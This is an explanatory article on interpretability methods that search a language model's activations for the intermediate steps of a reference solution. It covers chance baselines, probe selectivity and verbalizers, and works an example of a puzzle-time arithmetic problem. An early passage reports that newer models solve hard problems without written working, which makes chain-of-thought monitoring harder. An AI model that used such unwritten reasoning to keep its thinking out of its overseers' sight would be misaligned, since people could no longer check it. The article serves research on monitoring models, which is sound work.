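# What the presence or absence of a reference solution's steps in activations shows about a model's internal reasoning

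## How steps are counted, and what a count could mean

A language model can often answer an arithmetic or logic problem without writing out any working. To find out whether it goes through the working internally, researchers can examine its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between the question and the answer. One common way is to fix a worked solution in advance (the reference solution), search the activations for the result of each step, and count how many are found. Suppose the reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. For several reasons, finding 30 and 40 would not prove that the model solved the problem as a pupil would, and finding neither would not prove that it guessed or did something quite unlike arithmetic.

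*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls this silent reasoning implicit. In explicit reasoning, or chain of thought, a model writes out its steps as text. The experiments on implicit reasoning in the survey have mixed results. In some, early layers of the model compute an intermediate result and later layers use it. In others, the model goes directly from question to answer through an association it learned in training, without using the intermediate result.

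The question matters more now because models need written reasoning less. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier tested models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction by the base model, so the ability should keep growing with scale.

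### Activations and readouts

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. At each position it keeps one long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that at the first layer this vector holds little more than the identity of the token at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are its prediction of the next token. An activation is the state of the vector at one layer and one position, so a model with 30 layers produces 1,800 activations when it reads a 60-token question. Activations are not in words, so a researcher needs a readout, a method that turns an activation into a statement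 about its contents. Four kinds of readout are relevant to counting steps.

The logit lens takes an activation from an earlier layer and puts it through the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranked list of tokens, and if 30 is near the top, the researcher marks 30 as found. The method assumes that earlier layers store information in the same format as the last one.

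The Jacobian lens does not make that assumption. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to an activation shifts the model's final-layer vectors at the same position and at later ones, then averaged the effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix. The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix before the output step, then lists the tokens that such an activation makes the model more likely to produce, at that position or later. The logit lens computes softmax(W · norm(h)) and the Jacobian lens computes softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where h is the activation, W is the unembedding matrix, J is the averaged matrix for that layer, norm is a rescaling, and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities.

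A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict one quantity from activations. To look for the first product in problems like the one above, a researcher would collect activations from thousands of them, label each example with the first product, and fit the probe until it predicts that product in problems outside the training set.

A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences. One such system, LatentQA, learns from activations paired with a question and its correct answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives an example in which the activation comes from an instruction to reply with triumphant hubris, and the correct answer is that the assistant will sound self-satisfied.

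Neither lens is trained to detect a particular step, whereas probes and verbalizers are trained on examples of what they should report. That training makes them more powerful but also gives them more ways to be wrong.

### Latent reasoning models

Many of the experiments use latent reasoning models, which feed vectors back into themselves between question and answer instead of writing out their reasoning. A model that reasons in text must choose one token at the end of each pass and read it back in, losing whatever else the vector held, such as a second plausible next step. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, describes how feeding back the vector itself avoids this loss, so the model can in principle carry several candidate steps at once.

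Two models of this kind recur in the literature, Coconut and CODI. Coconut starts as a model that reasons in text, and training replaces its written steps with vectors in stages until no written steps remain. To answer a question, it feeds each final-layer vector back in as its next input, a fixed number of times, before producing any words. CODI is trained alongside a model that reasons in text, and the training pulls the two models' activations together at one key token. Like Coconut, it feeds its vectors back in, but it first passes each one through a small two-layer network.

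Steps are easier to count in these models because a researcher knows to look in the handful of vectors between the question and the answer. But both models learn from worked solutions, which makes them more likely than most models to hold the steps of such a solution. A result from Coconut may therefore not carry over to a model without that training.

Different readouts of the same vectors can show a value with different clarity. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) looks for the one intermediate value of a two-step calculation in a latent reasoning model. The logit lens gave that value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the position, while a linear probe's confidence approached 1. With a cut-off of 0.8, the logit lens would have missed a step that the probe found.

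### The encoding count

Take a problem about a puzzle lover, Carmen, who needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus; how long does that take her? Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, put this problem to a Coconut model built on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. It answered 70, correctly. They then applied the model's output step to each of the vectors it had produced before the answer. These were the three highest entries for each:

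| Vector | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 0 | a marker | 3 | 10 |
| Latent 1 | 30 | −20 | 20 |
| Latent 2 | a marker | a blank | "whereas" |
| Latent 3 | a marker | 5 | 8 |
| Latent 4 | 40 | 7.0 | 44 |
| Latent 5 | a marker | 30 | a marker |
| Latent 6 | 70 | 70 (a second token for the same number) | 74 |

This is some of the clearest evidence of its kind. The first pair of numbers from the question appears first, followed by their product, then the second pair, its product, and finally the sum.

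Researchers can summarize a table like this with an encoding count. Suppose the reference solution has intermediate values s₁ to sₙ, excluding the final answer. The researcher chooses a readout, which layers and positions to search, and a threshold, such as the ten highest entries. Step i scores 1 if the readout gives sᵢ within the threshold at any searched layer and position, and 0 otherwise. The encoding count is the sum of these scores, which researchers often report as a share of n. In Carmen's problem, the values are 30 and 40, and the count is 2 of 2.

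The count depends heavily on the word "any". The number 30 ranks first at Latent 1, second at Latent 5 and tenth at Latent 0, and each of these alone would have been enough to count the step. The search covers 70 entries, 10 for each of 7 vectors, and several are numbers that belong to no step of the solution, such as 44, 300 and 332. Extending the same search to every layer and position of the 30-layer model above would cover 18,000 entries.

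The count also includes only values, not the operations that produce them. A model that added up Carmen's time puzzle by puzzle would pass through 10, 20, 30, 35, 40, 45 and so on up to 70. It would score 2 of 2 without multiplying 5 by 8. Searching for the operations as well is not much help with these models, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that signs such as + and × rarely appear in the lists, and left them out of their search.

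Dilgren and Wiegreffe's own test was stricter than a count. It works backwards from the final answer and checks that the numbers going into each step appear at an earlier position than the step's result. The solution passes only if every step does. The strict version of the test requires all the numbers to appear in the vectors, while a looser version also accepts numbers given in the question. Carmen's problem passes the strict version, since 3 and 10 come before 30, 5 and 8 before 40, and both products before 70. A four-step solution with one of its three intermediate values missing would fail the test, though a count would score it at two thirds. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that whole solutions appear in 65 to 93 percent of correctly answered problems under the looser version. That figure should not be compared with the share of steps found, because the two measure different quantities.

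Counting the final answer as a step distorts the score. In Carmen's problem, 70 is the result of the third step, and including it would give 3 of 3. But when a model answers correctly, the answer has to head the list at the position where the model produces it, because that list is the model's output. Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat this part of their search as trivially true for correct answers. A model that had memorised "70" would score 1 of 3 with no reasoning, and the distortion is worse for shorter solutions. Restricting the check to wrong answers does not solve this, because in 46.5 to 56 percent of those, depending on the model, the correct answer was still among the ten highest entries at the answer position.

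### What could lie behind a high count

Researchers usually hope the explanation is stepwise computation, in which the model works out 30 and 40, then uses both to get 70. If the model did this and the readout works reasonably well, the count will be high.

The count will also be high if the search was wide enough to find the values by chance. Small round numbers are common both in arithmetic problems and in the lists that a lens produces, so 30 could appear among thousands of entries even if the model never computed the product.

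The readout, rather than the model, may have done the arithmetic. The activations may hold only the numbers 10 and 3 from the question, and a flexible enough probe can learn to multiply them. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in an activation from one that something else can compute from it. A verbalizer, which is itself a language model, can go further by reconstructing the question from the activation and solving it.

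The last explanation, that the model computed the steps but got its answer another way, is the hardest to detect from the counts. A model that met Carmen's problem in training could take a shortcut and produce 70 by association, while 30 and 40 sit unused in its activations. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold information that no later computation uses, including leftovers from earlier processing.

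These explanations can also be true together. A model may solve some problems step by step and recall the answers to others, and a count averaged over a thousand problems will mix the two.

### What could lie behind a low count

A low count may simply mean that the model did not compute the reference solution's steps, and instead guessed or used a shortcut.

The readout may instead have missed steps that were present. A lens that lists single tokens has trouble with a number that the model splits into several tokens, and a value may be in a layer that nobody searched.

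Third, the model may have solved the problem correctly by another route. A crossword takes Carmen as long as two sudokus, so 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take as long as 6 + 8 = 14 sudokus, and 14 × 5 = 70. This reasoning is sound, but it scores 0 of 2 because its intermediate values (6 and 14) differ from those in the reference solution. Alternative solutions are common enough that Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for a median of five valid solutions per question.

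Finally, the model may have computed the answer in a way that no list of worked solutions would contain. For example, it might compute the total's rough size and its last digit separately, then combine them. The model would be working out the answer rather than guessing or recalling it, but it would never represent 30, 14, or any other intermediate number that a person would write down. Adding more reference solutions would therefore not raise the count.

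### Weighing one explanation against another

With so many explanations for either result, asking whether a count "supports" stepwise computation is too vague. The useful question is how much likelier the count is under stepwise computation than under a named rival. That number is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(count if explanation A is true) ÷ P(count if explanation B is true)

A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of A over B by 10, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however high the count is. For example, a correct model shows the final answer under every explanation, so finding that answer has a ratio of 1.

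When the alternative explanation is luck, the likelihood ratio depends on two rates. The detection rate, d, is how often the search finds a value that the model computed. The chance rate, q, is how often it finds a value that the model did not compute. If the n values are independent, finding c of them gives a likelihood ratio of (d/q)^c × ((1 − d)/(1 − q))^(n − c).

Suppose the search finds 80 percent of computed values and 10 percent of the others by chance. Then finding 2 of 2 in Carmen's problem favours stepwise computation over luck by 64 to 1. If a wider search raises the chance rate to 60 percent, the same count favours it by less than 2 to 1. At the original rates, finding 0 of 2 is evidence against stepwise computation by about 20 to 1, but if the readout finds only 15 percent of the values that the model computes, those odds shrink to 1.1 to 1. Real values are not quite independent,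 since a search loose enough to produce 30 by accident will probably produce 40 as well, and the formula then overstates the strength of the evidence from several finds.

Each ratio compares only two explanations. The 64 to 1 ratio for the 2 of 2 result is against luck. Against a shortcut that runs alongside genuine steps, the ratio for the same result is about 1, because the values are in the activations either way and the readout finds them equally often. A better lens or more problems would not change that ratio. To separate these two explanations, a researcher has to change the 30 inside the model and see whether the 70 changes with it.

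## Checking a high count against chance

Even a count of 2 of 2 is uninformative without knowing how many of the steps would have appeared by chance. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of this chance rate, and an experiment can measure it.

### How often a number turns up by luck

Call each combination of a layer and a position a cell. Suppose that a readout lists ten numbers per cell, out of about 1,000 that could appear, and that it picks them at random when the model has computed nothing. The number 30 then has a 1 percent chance of being in any one list. Over N cells, the chance that it is in at least one list is

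chance rate = 1 − (1 − 10/1,000)^N

| Search | Cells | One given value turns up by luck | Two given values both turn up by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten entries, 6 vectors | 6 | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Ten entries, 30 layers × 25 positions | 750 | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| Top entry only, 30 layers × 25 positions | 750 | 53% | 28% |

A search through the vectors that a latent reasoning model feeds back to itself covers about six cells. Searching every layer of a 30-layer model while it reads a short question covers 750 cells.

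The difference matters because a readout can find computed values at most 100 percent of the time. Finding one value therefore favours computation over luck by at most 1 divided by the chance rate. That limit is 17 to 1 for a search of six cells and practically 1 to 1 for 750. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem for the 750-cell search, since more than half of all uncomputed values would turn up even if only the top entry counted. Choosing the layer and position on one set of problems and counting the steps on another helps more, because the second search then covers a single cell.

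Neuroscience has a well-known case of the same error. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on a version of the language model BERT with random weights instead of trained ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations still correlated, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, with whether the sentence was positive or negative. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove these weak correlations.

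Hand-picked examples have the same weakness. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the logit lens to a latent reasoning model built on GPT-2 and prints the top five entries for each of six vectors. In a problem about sheep, the intermediate values 80 and 160 rank high at the second and fourth positions. If the lists were random, two given values would both appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 problems. But the test set has 1,319 problems, so a model that computed nothing would still produce about one such example on average. The paper calls the analysis qualitative. Its second example, about a dance class, has the values 33 and 495 at the same two positions. That regularity is more persuasive than either example alone, and a researcher could test it on the whole set.

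### Why real chance rates differ

The numbers in readouts are not random. Dilgren and Wiegreffe printed the complete top-ten lists for Carmen's puzzle problem in a workshop version of their paper, and the lists differ from the calculation in several ways.

Some numbers are common. For example, 20 is in three of the seven lists, although no step of the reference solution produces it. The entries within a list also resemble each other. The list for Latent 1 has 3, 33, 300, 3000 and the word "Thirty" ranked below 30, and the list for Latent 4 has 35, 41, 44 and 50 ranked below 40. Ten such entries amount to fewer than ten separate guesses, but a wrong value close to the right one still has far more than a 1 percent chance of being among them. The list for Latent 2 is almost entirely punctuation, markers and words such as "whereas", and 75 is its only ordinary number.

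The search also finds numbers from the question, so if a step's result equals one of them, a match doesn't show whether the model computed the result or copied it. Numbers longer than one token add more accidental matches. Dilgren and Wiegreffe let the first non-zero number token stand for the whole number, so a 5 in the list counts as 0.5.

The cells in a search across layers are also far from independent. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the vectors at neighbouring layers are similar. If 750 cells amounted to only 75 independent draws, the chance rate for one value would fall from 99.95 to 53 percent.

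A deliberately wrong solution to Carmen's problem illustrates the size of these effects. Someone who mixes up the puzzles might multiply the 10 minutes by the 8 sudokus and the 5 minutes by the 3 crosswords, getting 80 and 15, for a total of 95. Both intermediate values are in the lists, with 15 in seventh place at Latent 0 and 80 in fourth place at Latent 3. The encoding count is therefore 2 of 2, the same as for the correct solution. If the lists were random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 200. One example can't establish a rate, but this one is a reason to measure the chance rate instead of trusting the formula.

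### Searching for whole solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe did measure it, using two versions each of Coconut and CODI, one built on GPT-2 Small and the other on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 1 billion parameters. They used school arithmetic problems from GSM8k-Aug, which have solutions of one to eight steps. They left out two collections of logic puzzles, on which the models gave almost the same answers without any latent vectors. After they dropped problems whose written solution did not end in the right answer, 1,194 test problems remained. The models' accuracy on the full test set ranged from 33 to 56 percent.

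Each model fed six vectors back to itself, and the researchers took the ten highest logit lens entries at each position. For three of the models, ten entries covered at least 90 percent of the probability in a typical problem. CODI on Llama would have needed 5,000 entries for the same coverage, but the researchers used ten for consistency.

They ran both the strict version of their backward search and the looser one, which also accepts starting numbers from the question. Both versions first check whether the final answer is among the ten entries at the answer position, and stop if it isn't.

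For the baseline, they took solutions to other problems with the same number of steps and ran the same search for those. The workshop version gives the fullest results, for the two models built on GPT-2 Small:

| Share of problems in which the search found a solution | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, one reference solution | 54% | 5% |
| The same, numbers from the question allowed | 85% | 61% |
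| Correct answers, any known solution | 65% | 8% |
| The same, numbers from the question allowed | 93% | 71% |
| Correct answers, one random solution | 1% | 1% |
| Correct answers, best of five random solutions | 7% | 2% |
| Wrong answers, any known solution, numbers from the question allowed | 36% | 24% |

For CODI and the two models built on Llama, the search found a known solution in 65 to 71 percent of correct answers when numbers from the question were allowed, but in only 8 to 17 percent when they were not. Across all four models, it found a known solution in 24 to 36 percent of wrong answers. The rate for the best of five random solutions was 2 to 8 percent.

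The random solutions show that ten entries per position are not enough to fit just any solution. A typical problem had five known solutions, which gave the search five chances to succeed, so Coconut's 93 percent should be compared with the 7 percent for the best of five random solutions. For a single reference solution, the rates are 85 percent and 1 percent. With a chance rate of 7 percent, finding one of several solutions favours real encoding over this kind of luck by at most 14 to 1.

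This baseline is easy to beat, though. When a model has answered correctly, the real solution passes the first check automatically, and the looser version takes the solution's starting numbers from the question. A solution borrowed from another problem has different starting numbers and usually a different answer, so if the search applies the same rules, all of these must turn up by chance. The 7 percent is therefore the chance rate for an unrelated solution. It is a poor guide to how often the search would accept wrong solutions made from the problem's own numbers, such as the one that gave 80 and 15. The search would have rejected that one only because 95 is not among the ten entries at the answer position.

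How much the search has to find also matters. Of the roughly 400 problems that Coconut on GPT-2 Small answered correctly, 187 had two-step solutions. Such a solution usually has only one number left to find, its intermediate value, because the answer and the question's numbers are given. The search succeeded in 99 percent of these cases, far more than the 7 percent or so that random lists would give over seven positions. This is strong evidence that the value is there, but calling one number "a whole solution" overstates what the search found.

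Allowing numbers from the question makes the most difference for the other three models. Their lists seldom include those numbers, so the strict search nearly always fails. The allowance is reasonable because a model can look up the question's numbers at any point. But for these models, the looser search shows only that the intermediate results are present and in the right order, not which inputs produced them.

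The comparison with wrong answers is harder to interpret, because much of the gap between correct and wrong answers comes from the search's first check and not from missing steps. For Coconut, the share of problems where the search found a solution falls from 93 percent for correct answers to 36 percent for wrong ones. But the search stops when the correct answer is missing from the answer position, which happened in 424 of Coconut's 793 wrong answers. If the 36 percent is a share of all 793, as it appears to be, the search found a solution in about 77 percent of the 369 problems where it could have succeeded. The same adjustment for CODI gives 48 percent, against 71 percent for correct answers.

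The correct steps could also be present if the model worked step by step and made a mistake. One problem asks how much money Bailey started with, if she received 5 dollars a week for 8 weeks and ended up with 100. The correct solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140. Its top entry at Latent 1 was 40, the correct first result, and it seems to have then added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. A high rate among wrong answers could mean that the values appear regardless of how the model reaches its answer, or that the model computed most of the steps correctly and got one wrong.

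Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the models probably solve these problems by computing intermediate steps and combining them. They call their evidence "correlational rather than causal", because finding a solution in the vectors does not prove that the model uses it. Their baselines support the claim that the steps are present in the vectors, most strongly for Coconut on GPT-2 Small.

### Comparing with a random model

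Another way to estimate chance is to keep the solution and replace the model. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* with a method called MechanisticProbe. It examines attention weights, the numbers that determine how much information each position in the text takes from each earlier one.

In the simplest task, GPT-2 reads 16 numbers and has to give the k-th smallest. The reference solution is a small tree with two steps, which are to pick out the k smallest numbers and then take the largest of those. MechanisticProbe takes the attention weights from the last position, averages them over the attention heads (the units that compute attention in parallel in each layer), and uses two classifiers to try to recover the tree from these averages. The first predicts which of the 16 numbers are among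 the k smallest, and the second predicts which of those is the answer. Both give each case the label of the most similar known cases, a simple method meant to keep the probe from learning the task itself.

To turn the results into scores, Hou and colleagues ran the same classifiers on a GPT-2 with random weights:

score = (F_model − F_random) ÷ (1 − F_random)

F is the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms. A score of 0 means no improvement on the random network, and 1, or 100 percent, means perfect recovery.

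The subtraction makes a large difference. With k = 2, the classifier has to identify which of the two smallest numbers is the answer, so guessing would be right half the time. Using attention from random weights, it reached an F1 of 73 percent. With the ordinary GPT-2, which could not do the task, it reached 79 percent, which the formula reduces to a score of 21. After fine-tuning, F1 rose to 99 percent and the score to 98. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats cases where a result beats guessing but not a random network as harder than the correlations in BERT, because correcting for the number of tests does not remove them.

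Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 got no answers right for any k from 1 to 8. Hou and colleagues still gave it scores of 6 to 26 percent for finding the k smallest numbers and up to 21 percent for picking the answer among them. They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each k on almost a million lists. These copies answered 91 to more than 99 percent of the test lists correctly, and their scores rose to 77 to 94 percent for finding the numbers and 88 to 98 percent for picking the answer. The improvement is large, but a model that never answers correctly can still score 26 percent, so beating a random network is a weak test. Comparing the model with itself before it learned the task is stricter.

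Information can be present without being used, so Hou and colleagues also removed attention heads from the fine-tuned models. Some heads attend mainly to numbers of a particular rank in size, others to particular places in the list. Removing the 10 percent of heads most specialised by size caused a large drop in accuracy, while removing 40 percent of those specialised by place made little difference. The researchers take this as evidence that the model reasons along the tree. The result does show that the size-specialised heads matter, but any method of finding the k-th smallest number depends on size, including one that never picks out the k smallest first, so it does not distinguish the tree from other methods.

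The order in which the scores rise across layers is better evidence for two stages. The score for finding the k smallest numbers was high from the first layers, while the score for picking the answer stayed low until layer 10 of 12. On harder lists of 64 numbers, the second score fell to zero at around k = 20 while the first stayed above 30 percent, as one would expect if the model could still find the k smallest numbers but could no longer pick the answer from them.

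The results for LLaMA, an older Meta model with 7 billion parameters, are less consistent. On science questions from the ARC collection, its score for picking out the useful statements was 97 percent, but it answered only 56 percent of the questions correctly. On ProofWriter logic problems with 24 statements each, that score was 9 percent, yet it answered 86 percent correctly. Comparing these scores across tasks is evidently a poor guide to which task the model does better on.

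The link was closer within ProofWriter. Over 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 problems, LLaMA's accuracy correlated at 0.71 with its score for placing the useful statements in the tree, and at 0.27 with its score for picking them out. LLaMA was also more robust to a misleading change to an irrelevant statement when its placement score was high. Difficulty might explain much of this. As problems grew from 2 statements to 24, accuracy fell from 95 to 86 percent and the placement score from 100 to 80, so a sample with more short problems would tend to score higher on both.

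Hou and colleagues conclude that in many cases the models do reason in multiple steps. Their results make a fair case that the fine-tuned GPT-2 first selects numbers and then chooses among them. This is modest multi-step reasoning, since the tree has only one level above its starting numbers. They limited ProofWriter to equally shallow problems, about 70 percent of the data, because deeper ones let a model combine the statements in more than one order. Deeper trees appear only in ARC, where LLaMA got little more than half the answers right. Attention weights show which inputs the model drew on, but not what it computed from them. For Carmen's problem, attention to 10 and 3 would be consistent with either multiplying them or using them to recall the answer.

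### Baselines to report with a count

The two kinds of baseline answer different questions, and neither can replace the other. Random weights destroy nearly everything the model has learned, so a logit lens on such a model will list more or less arbitrary tokens, and almost any trained model will beat it. Solutions from other problems leave the model intact but change all the numbers. A count becomes much easier to judge when it comes with several comparisons:

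| Run the same search on | If the real count is clearly higher, this rules out |
|---|---|
| Solutions to other problems, with the same number of steps and the same number of attempts | Lists so full of numbers that any solution fits |
| Wrong solutions made from the question's own numbers | Values that turn up because they resemble numbers in the question or follow easily from them |
| The same model before it learned the task | Information that is there whether or not the model can solve the problem |
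| The same architecture with random weights | Patterns that come from the architecture and the input alone |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder disturbances, such as resetting a single block of layers or rotating the activations at random. Several need at most one extra run of the model, and none requires retraining. With B random comparisons, the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this good by chance) for a single problem is 1/(B + 1). That minimum is about 17 percent with five random solutions and just below 5 percent with 20. An average over a thousand problems can use fewer random solutions per problem.

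Researchers should report how many cells and entries they searched, and whether they chose them before seeing the results. They can then correct the count with the formula that Hou and colleagues used for their scores. Suppose a search finds 60 percent of the reference solution's steps, but also 50 percent of the steps in wrong solutions made from the same numbers. The corrected figure is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20 percent. The model computed 20 percent of the reference steps if the readout finds every computed step, and more if the readout misses some.

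## Ruling out that the readout worked out the steps itself

A count well above chance can still come from a readout that did the arithmetic itself. The four numbers in Carmen's question determine the result of every step, so a readout that recovers them can compute 30 and 40 whether or not the model did. It can also compute the 80 and 15 of the mistaken solution, or the 14 of the solution that converts crosswords into sudokus.

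Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality. If h stands for the activations, Q for the question and s for the result of a step, then

I(h; s) ≤ I(Q; s)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model computes h from Q, so h cannot hold more information about s than Q does. If h preserves the whole question, the two sides are equal. The first layer's activations, taken together, then already hold all the information about 30 that any later layer could. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that in these terms a probe that finds a property is no different from one that learns to work it out, and it recommends using the best probe available. That advice doesn't suit counting steps, because a good enough probe would find every step of every solution.

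For a count to mean anything, "present" has to mean easy to read, and what is easy depends on the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain the opponent's plans in full, but only a reader with enough computing power can extract them. Their measure, usable information, starts from a set V of predictors that the reader is allowed to use:

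I_V(h → s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s | h)

H_V(s) is the lowest average error that any predictor in V can reach without the activations, and H_V(s | h) is the lowest it can reach with them. A predictor's error is −log of the probability it gave the true value. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(s) − H_V(s | h) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, the difference is proportional to R², the share of variance that the regression explains.

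Computation can create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. Decrypting a message makes its contents usable to a reader who could not break the code. Similarly, a model that multiplies 10 by 3 and stores the product makes 30 usable to a readout that can only take weighted sums. A test should therefore check whether the same kind of readout recovers intermediate values better from the activations than from the question's numbers alone.

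### What a linear probe can work out

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and adds a constant, which seems too simple to do arithmetic. But suppose that two such probes read a and b perfectly:

a = u · h + c

b = v · h + d

Adding the two equations gives a + b = (u + v) · h + (c + d), which is also a linear probe. A probe trained on sums will find these weights and predict the sums in new problems too, even if the model never added anything. The same is true of a − b or 2a + 3b. A linear probe that predicts a sum may therefore show only that the two numbers were readable.

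A linear probe can't compute a × b exactly from a and b, because no weighted sum of the two equals their product. But a weighted sum can come close. If a and b are whole numbers from 1 to 10, chosen independently, the best one is 5.5a + 5.5b − 30.25, which explains 88 percent of the variance in the products. It gives 41.25 for 10 × 3, 9 × 4, 8 × 5 and 7 × 6, because each pair adds up to 13. An R² of 0.88 would look like good evidence that the model stores the product, so a researcher should check whether the probe can distinguish pairs that have the same sum.

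Whether a linear probe can work out a product itself also depends on how the model stores numbers. If the probe can read log a and log b from an activation, it can also read log(a × b), which is their sum. It can read these logarithms in any model that has a separate direction for each number, because it can give each direction whatever weight it needs.

More flexible probes don't need such luck. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) treats linear probes as the lowest level of a hierarchy. Probes at the next level can multiply two linear readings, so they can compute a × b exactly from a and b. In one of the paper's tests, on agreement between tokens, these probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points of AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. The score alone can't show whether such a gain arose because the model stored the property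 in a form that linear probes miss or because the probe computed more of it itself.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

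| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes have similar accuracy on the real task. But the largest could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

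A control task for arithmetic could give each pair of numbers a and b a random "result". This would expose a probe that memorises a multiplication table, but not a linear probe that does addition itself. A linear probe that can read only a and b will predict a + b perfectly and a random table very poorly, so its selectivity will be close to the maximum even though the model added nothing. A better control for sums is another sum that the problem gives no reason to compute, such as the 10 minutes for a crossword plus the 8 sudokus. If the probe reads this 18 as easily as a sum that the solution needs, its success with the needed sum is not evidence that the model computed it.

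Another weakness of selectivity is that a probe's success on random labels may not come entirely from the probe, since activations that identify words well can also help with that task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which raises this objection, reports a probe that reached 74 percent accuracy on random labels. That would make it the least selective of those tested, but a separate test in the paper suggested the opposite.

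The labels in a control task should follow any pattern the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from written reasoning will lead to a correct direct answer when transplanted. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The same precaution makes sense for latent reasoning models, where the first product tends to appear at the same vector across problems.

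A linear probe may read a product perfectly even if the model never learned to compute it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a large enough collection of random nonlinear functions of the inputs makes almost any smooth function of those inputs linearly readable, and a × b is smooth. In a simulation, they passed two numbers through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small network with random weights. A linear probe recovered the two numbers as well as it did from a trained network once the random network was about 100 units wide, whereas language models are thousands of units wide.

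Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the prediction backwards, to see how much of the variation in the activations the numbers explain. At 1,024 units, the numbers explained about 0.2 of the variation in the random network and 0.78 or 0.99 in trained networks, depending on a training setting that penalises large weights. They also tested vision models, which fell between the random and trained extremes, but not language models. The backward test is too strict for counting steps, because a model could compute 30 and use it while most of the activation carries grammar and subject matter. A more suitable test from the same work is to train a probe under one set of conditions and test it under another, for example training it on crossword problems and testing it on sheep problems with larger numbers. Very wide random networks came close to passing this kind of test too, so a comparison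 with random weights is still necessary.

### Verbalizers on competition problems

Verbalizers are far more powerful than any of these probes because they are language models, which can do arithmetic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The first receives a single activation in place of a word's vector and writes a short description. The second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second copy's output is close to the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards true descriptions.

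In July 2026, researchers tested whether the openly available versions could reveal how a model solves a mathematics problem without written reasoning. They gave three models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) about 900 problems from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. The models saw ten solved examples, then the problem repeated five times, and had to answer immediately. The researchers verbalized the activation at the last position before the answer, taken from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

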